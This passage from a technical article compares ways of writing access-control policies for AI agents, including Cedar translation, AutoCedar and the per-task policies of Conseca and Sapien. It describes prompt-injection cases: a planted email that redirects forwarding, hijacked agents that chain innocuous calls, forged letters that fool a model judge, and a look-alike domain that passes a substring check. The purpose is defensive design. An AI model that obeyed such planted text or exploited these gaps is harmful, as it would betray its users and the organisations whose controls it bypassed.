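| Allow a customer ten transfers a day across all concurrent sessions | AgentCore sees only one session's history at a time | Keep the count in the bank's own database |

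This approach suits an organisation that already has precise written rules for its staff, because the remaining work is mostly transcription. The main objection is that a sentence clear enough for staff can still have more than one translation. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". For example, a document might allow refunds "when the customer is a gold member or the product is defective and the amount is under $500". This could become a valid Cedar policy that applies the $500 limit to all these refunds, or one that applies it only to defective products and lets gold members get refunds of any size.

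Even a sentence that seems precise can be translated into a rule that doesn't match it. One of AWS's sample rules lets an agent attempt no more than three refunds on the same account within an hour. The translation counts request events, and AWS explains that a denied refund still uses up one of the three attempts. But according to AWS's documentation, request events cover only authorised calls. By that definition, an agent could make three attempts that the gateway denied and still have three left, more than the sentence allows.

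### Well formed, consistent and faithful

A policy is *well formed* if it parses and uses the schema's names and types correctly. It is *consistent* with other policies if it doesn't contradict them or cancel them out. It is *faithful* if it permits exactly what its author meant to permit. A program can prove that a Cedar policy is well formed and consistent by comparing it with a schema and with other policies, but it can't check that the policy is faithful to an intention that exists only in someone's head or in an ambiguous sentence.

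Suppose the bank already permits refunds of up to $500 at any hour. The compliance team then decides that refunds may happen only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and only for $2,500 or less. In AWS's example, the service translates a sentence like this into a permit with two conditions. If a is the amount and t is the time in hours, the old and new permits together allow a refund when

(a ≤ 500) ∨ ((9 ≤ t ≤ 17) ∧ (a ≤ 2500))

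Both policies are well formed, and they are consistent because two permits can't contradict each other. Neither is redundant, because only the old one covers a $400 refund at 3 a.m. and only the new one covers a $2,000 refund at noon. The agent can still refund $400 at 3 a.m., which the compliance team meant to stop, because the translation kept the permission but dropped the word "only". If the bank had no other permit for refunds, the same translation would have been faithful, because Cedar denies requests by default.

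A solver would immediately find the 3 a.m. refund if someone used it to check whether the policies permit any refund outside business hours. But that person would first have to state the intended rule again in formal terms.

Other checks take less work. AWS tells customers to read each policy beside its source sentence, and warns that validation doesn't confirm the meaning. The bank could also run the policy in AWS's logging mode before enforcing it, although someone reading the log might not notice a permitted refund at 3 a.m. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces a way to improve a formal policy using tests that customers write in plain language, but for a different product, which checks the accuracy of AI-generated answers.

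### Agreeing on the target first

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that formally states the intent before it writes the policy. In the paper's example, a musician shares her new album through an app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The app must refuse every request that the document doesn't describe.

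A language model first proposes a schema. It then works out how the sentences fit together. Here it should find that being a band member and being the producer are separate ways to get permission, while the embargo restricts both. It translates each sentence into a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves or rejects each piece.

Ordinary code then combines the approved pieces into bounds on the final policy. A *floor* is a set of requests that the policy must permit, and a *ceiling* is a set that it must not go beyond. If L contains every request in a floor, U is the ceiling and P is the set of requests that the policy permits, then the policy must satisfy

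L ⊆ P ⊆ U

For downloads, one floor contains requests from band members for tracks that aren't under embargo, and the other contains the same requests from the producer. The app must refuse everything else, so U equals L and only one set of permissions is correct. If it's unclear whether a document's list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify.

The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's analysis tools check it against the bounds. If the policy leaves out the embargo, the solver finds a request that the policy allows but the ceiling forbids, such as the producer downloading an embargoed track. AutoCedar returns this example to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. The model has 20 attempts by default and can't change the bounds. A correct ceiling for the bank's refunds would exclude the 3 a.m. refund, so AutoCedar would reject a policy containing both permits.

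#### What the tests measured

Vatsa and colleagues created CedarBench, a set of 221 policy-writing tasks. Seventy-nine modify official Cedar examples, and 142 cover other situations, such as revoking someone's access or granting it in an emergency. Each task supplies the schema and the bounds. AutoCedar found a passing policy for every task with each of two language models, taking fewer than three attempts on average and costing less than five cents per task.

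Another experiment varied the feedback on 100 of the tasks. The model passed 85 with one attempt and no sight of the bounds, 94 with repeated attempts and Cedar's ordinary error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback. These results show that a model can reach a formal target when someone supplies one, but they don't test whether AutoCedar can work out the right target from English.

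A separate test of 200 cases compared AutoCedar's policies with correct "gold" policies. For each case, a program produced the gold policy from a structured specification, and a language model rewrote the specification as an English requirement. AutoCedar received the English and the schema, but not the gold policy. Its policy permitted exactly the same requests as the gold policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

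AutoCedar finished 197 of the 200 cases. All 197 policies passed every formal check against the bounds it had calculated, but 19 were still wrong. In 17 of those 19, the floor (the set of requests the policy must permit) included requests that the gold policy denies, so AutoCedar had required the policy to permit too much.

The English in this test was probably clearer than most real documents, because a model wrote it from a complete specification. Vatsa and colleagues also used real requirements for a healthcare system, a course-registration system and a conference-management system, from which they derived 316 requests with known correct answers:

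| Method | Requests its schema could express | Of those, decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 253 | 109 |
| AutoCedar | 270 | 268 |

Most of the gap came from the healthcare system, where the directly generated policy used such broad categories that it decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly.

Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors always gives a policy that satisfies the bounds AutoCedar calculates. The search for a passing policy therefore can't explain much of the improvement on English requirements. The improvement more likely comes from breaking the document into small pieces and reviewing each one before combining them.

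This makes reviewing the schema crucial. Suppose the schema stores each user's role as text, and the condition for downloads becomes role == "band member". A member of one band can then download another band's album. The correct schema links each track to its album, the album to its band, and the band to its members. Vatsa and colleagues note that no later check can detect the mistake, because all later checks use the schema's vocabulary. A bank would make the same mistake if it let any supervisor approve a refund when it meant only the supervisor of the branch concerned.

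It isn't clear how often people would notice. In a blinded study, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers, but they compared excerpts from finished policies. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people approving the pieces.

### Writing a rule for each task

Even when a fixed rule is translated faithfully, it can't distinguish the refund the user requested from the theft that occurs during an inbox summary. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, instead writes a new policy for each request. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the model specifies whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against these conditions.

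In one example, Alice asks an agent to answer her urgent work emails. The policy lets it send mail from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", but doesn't let it delete anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 tasks involving files and email, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the model. They also planted an email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to go to an employee's address. The completion figures are averages over five runs:

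| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked improper forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permits everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, permits no changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca permitted the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in her urgent emails. A task-specific policy should do this, but the evidence is slight. The researchers invented the tasks, planted only one malicious message, and compared Conseca with two very crude fixed policies. One of these was "no changes", and a security expert could surely write a better fixed policy than that.

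Conseca also judges each call separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* objects that a hijacked agent could propose a series of calls that look harmless individually but together achieve an attacker's goal. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge the problem and give the example of flooding someone's inbox one email at a time. Later systems extend Conseca's approach. Progent can revise its policy during the task, and Sapien's policies restrict the order of calls. Zhou and Zhang also describe DRIFT, which derives an expected series of tool calls with limits on their parameters, and MiniScope, which selects permissions to cover the agent's proposed plan.

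#### Keeping the generator away from untrusted text

Tiffany and colleagues argue that one language model can restrain another without circularity, because the model that writes the initial policy never reads emails, web pages or tool results, so an attacker has no way to instruct it. It also has a single, well-defined job, while the agent may drift from its goal over dozens of steps. They compare this design to a program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then reads data from the network.

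The protection depends on what the developer trusts. Conseca's prototype treats email addresses and file names as trusted, but an address can be long enough to contain an instruction, and an outsider may have chosen the name of a downloaded attachment. Trusting less makes the policy less precise. Without the list of addresses, for example, the model might have to permit mail to anyone at the company instead of one team.

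Keeping attackers out doesn't help if the request is vague. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost anything an email tool can do. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and her inbox contains messages from two Bobs, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such requests and ask the user what she meant.

The request can also be clear but mistaken. If the user names the wrong file to delete, a policy faithful to the request permits the agent to delete it. Sapien isn't designed to catch this, and Tiffany and colleagues recommend a separate confirmation step for risky or unusual actions.

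The model may still mistranslate a good request. The stated reason in Conseca's policy for Alice is that each recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the condition only searches the address for "@work.com". It therefore accepts any address at the company, and even eve@work.com.attacker.example, which belongs to a different domain. The policy is well formed, and a reader who checked only the reason would find nothing wrong. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match the conditions.

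The main objection to task-specific policies is that users won't spend long reviewing a policy that the agent uses only once. A bank can spend a week reviewing a rule that will govern a million refunds, but a user won't do the same for one inbox summary. This objection applies even if the model writes such policies well on average.

The bank can limit the damage by having the gateway permit only calls that both a fixed policy and a task-specific one allow. If the model writes a task policy that mistakenly allows a $40,000 refund, the bank's fixed $500 limit still blocks it. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine Conseca with expert-written rules or user confirmation in high-risk cases, such as unlocking a door.

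### Conditions that a model judges

Some conditions are too hard to write as code, whoever writes the policy, so Sapien can consult a language model and Dogwood can use a text classifier. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's document requires the agent's gateway to reject any dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. The translated policy forbids the filing if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.2. The compliance team wrote an absolute rule with no threshold, so its enforcement depends on the service's default, which nobody at the bank chose.

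Judged conditions also weaken the determinism that AWS advertises, because the decision becomes

decision = F(request, j)

where j is the judge's answer. F is still deterministic, but the same request gets the same decision only if the judge gives the same answer. A language model may answer differently on another run, and a new version of a classifier may change its scores without anyone editing the policy. If the gateway logs j, an auditor can verify that the decision followed from it, but may not be able to reproduce j itself.

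A judge can also be consistently wrong. On one task, Sapien's judge rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the bank's data recorded it as a one-time payment. Judging is also slow. Tiffany and colleagues found that it added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task on AgentDojo, depending on the model. They instruct the policy writer to use a judge only for conditions that code can't check.

The harm a bad answer from the judge can do depends on where the judge's approval appears in the policy. Let D stand for the ordinary conditions and J for the judge's approval. If the policy permits a call when D ∧ J holds, the judge can only narrow what D permits, as in Sapien. Policy analysis can treat J as an unknown, just as it can treat a temporal condition. If the policy instead permits a call when D ∨ J holds, an attacker who fools the judge no longer needs to satisfy D.

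An exception to a forbid policy can have the same effect. Suppose the bank forbids refunds above $500 unless a language model finds a supervisor's approval in the customer's letter. If another policy permits the refund, someone can get $40,000 with a forged letter that passes the model's check.
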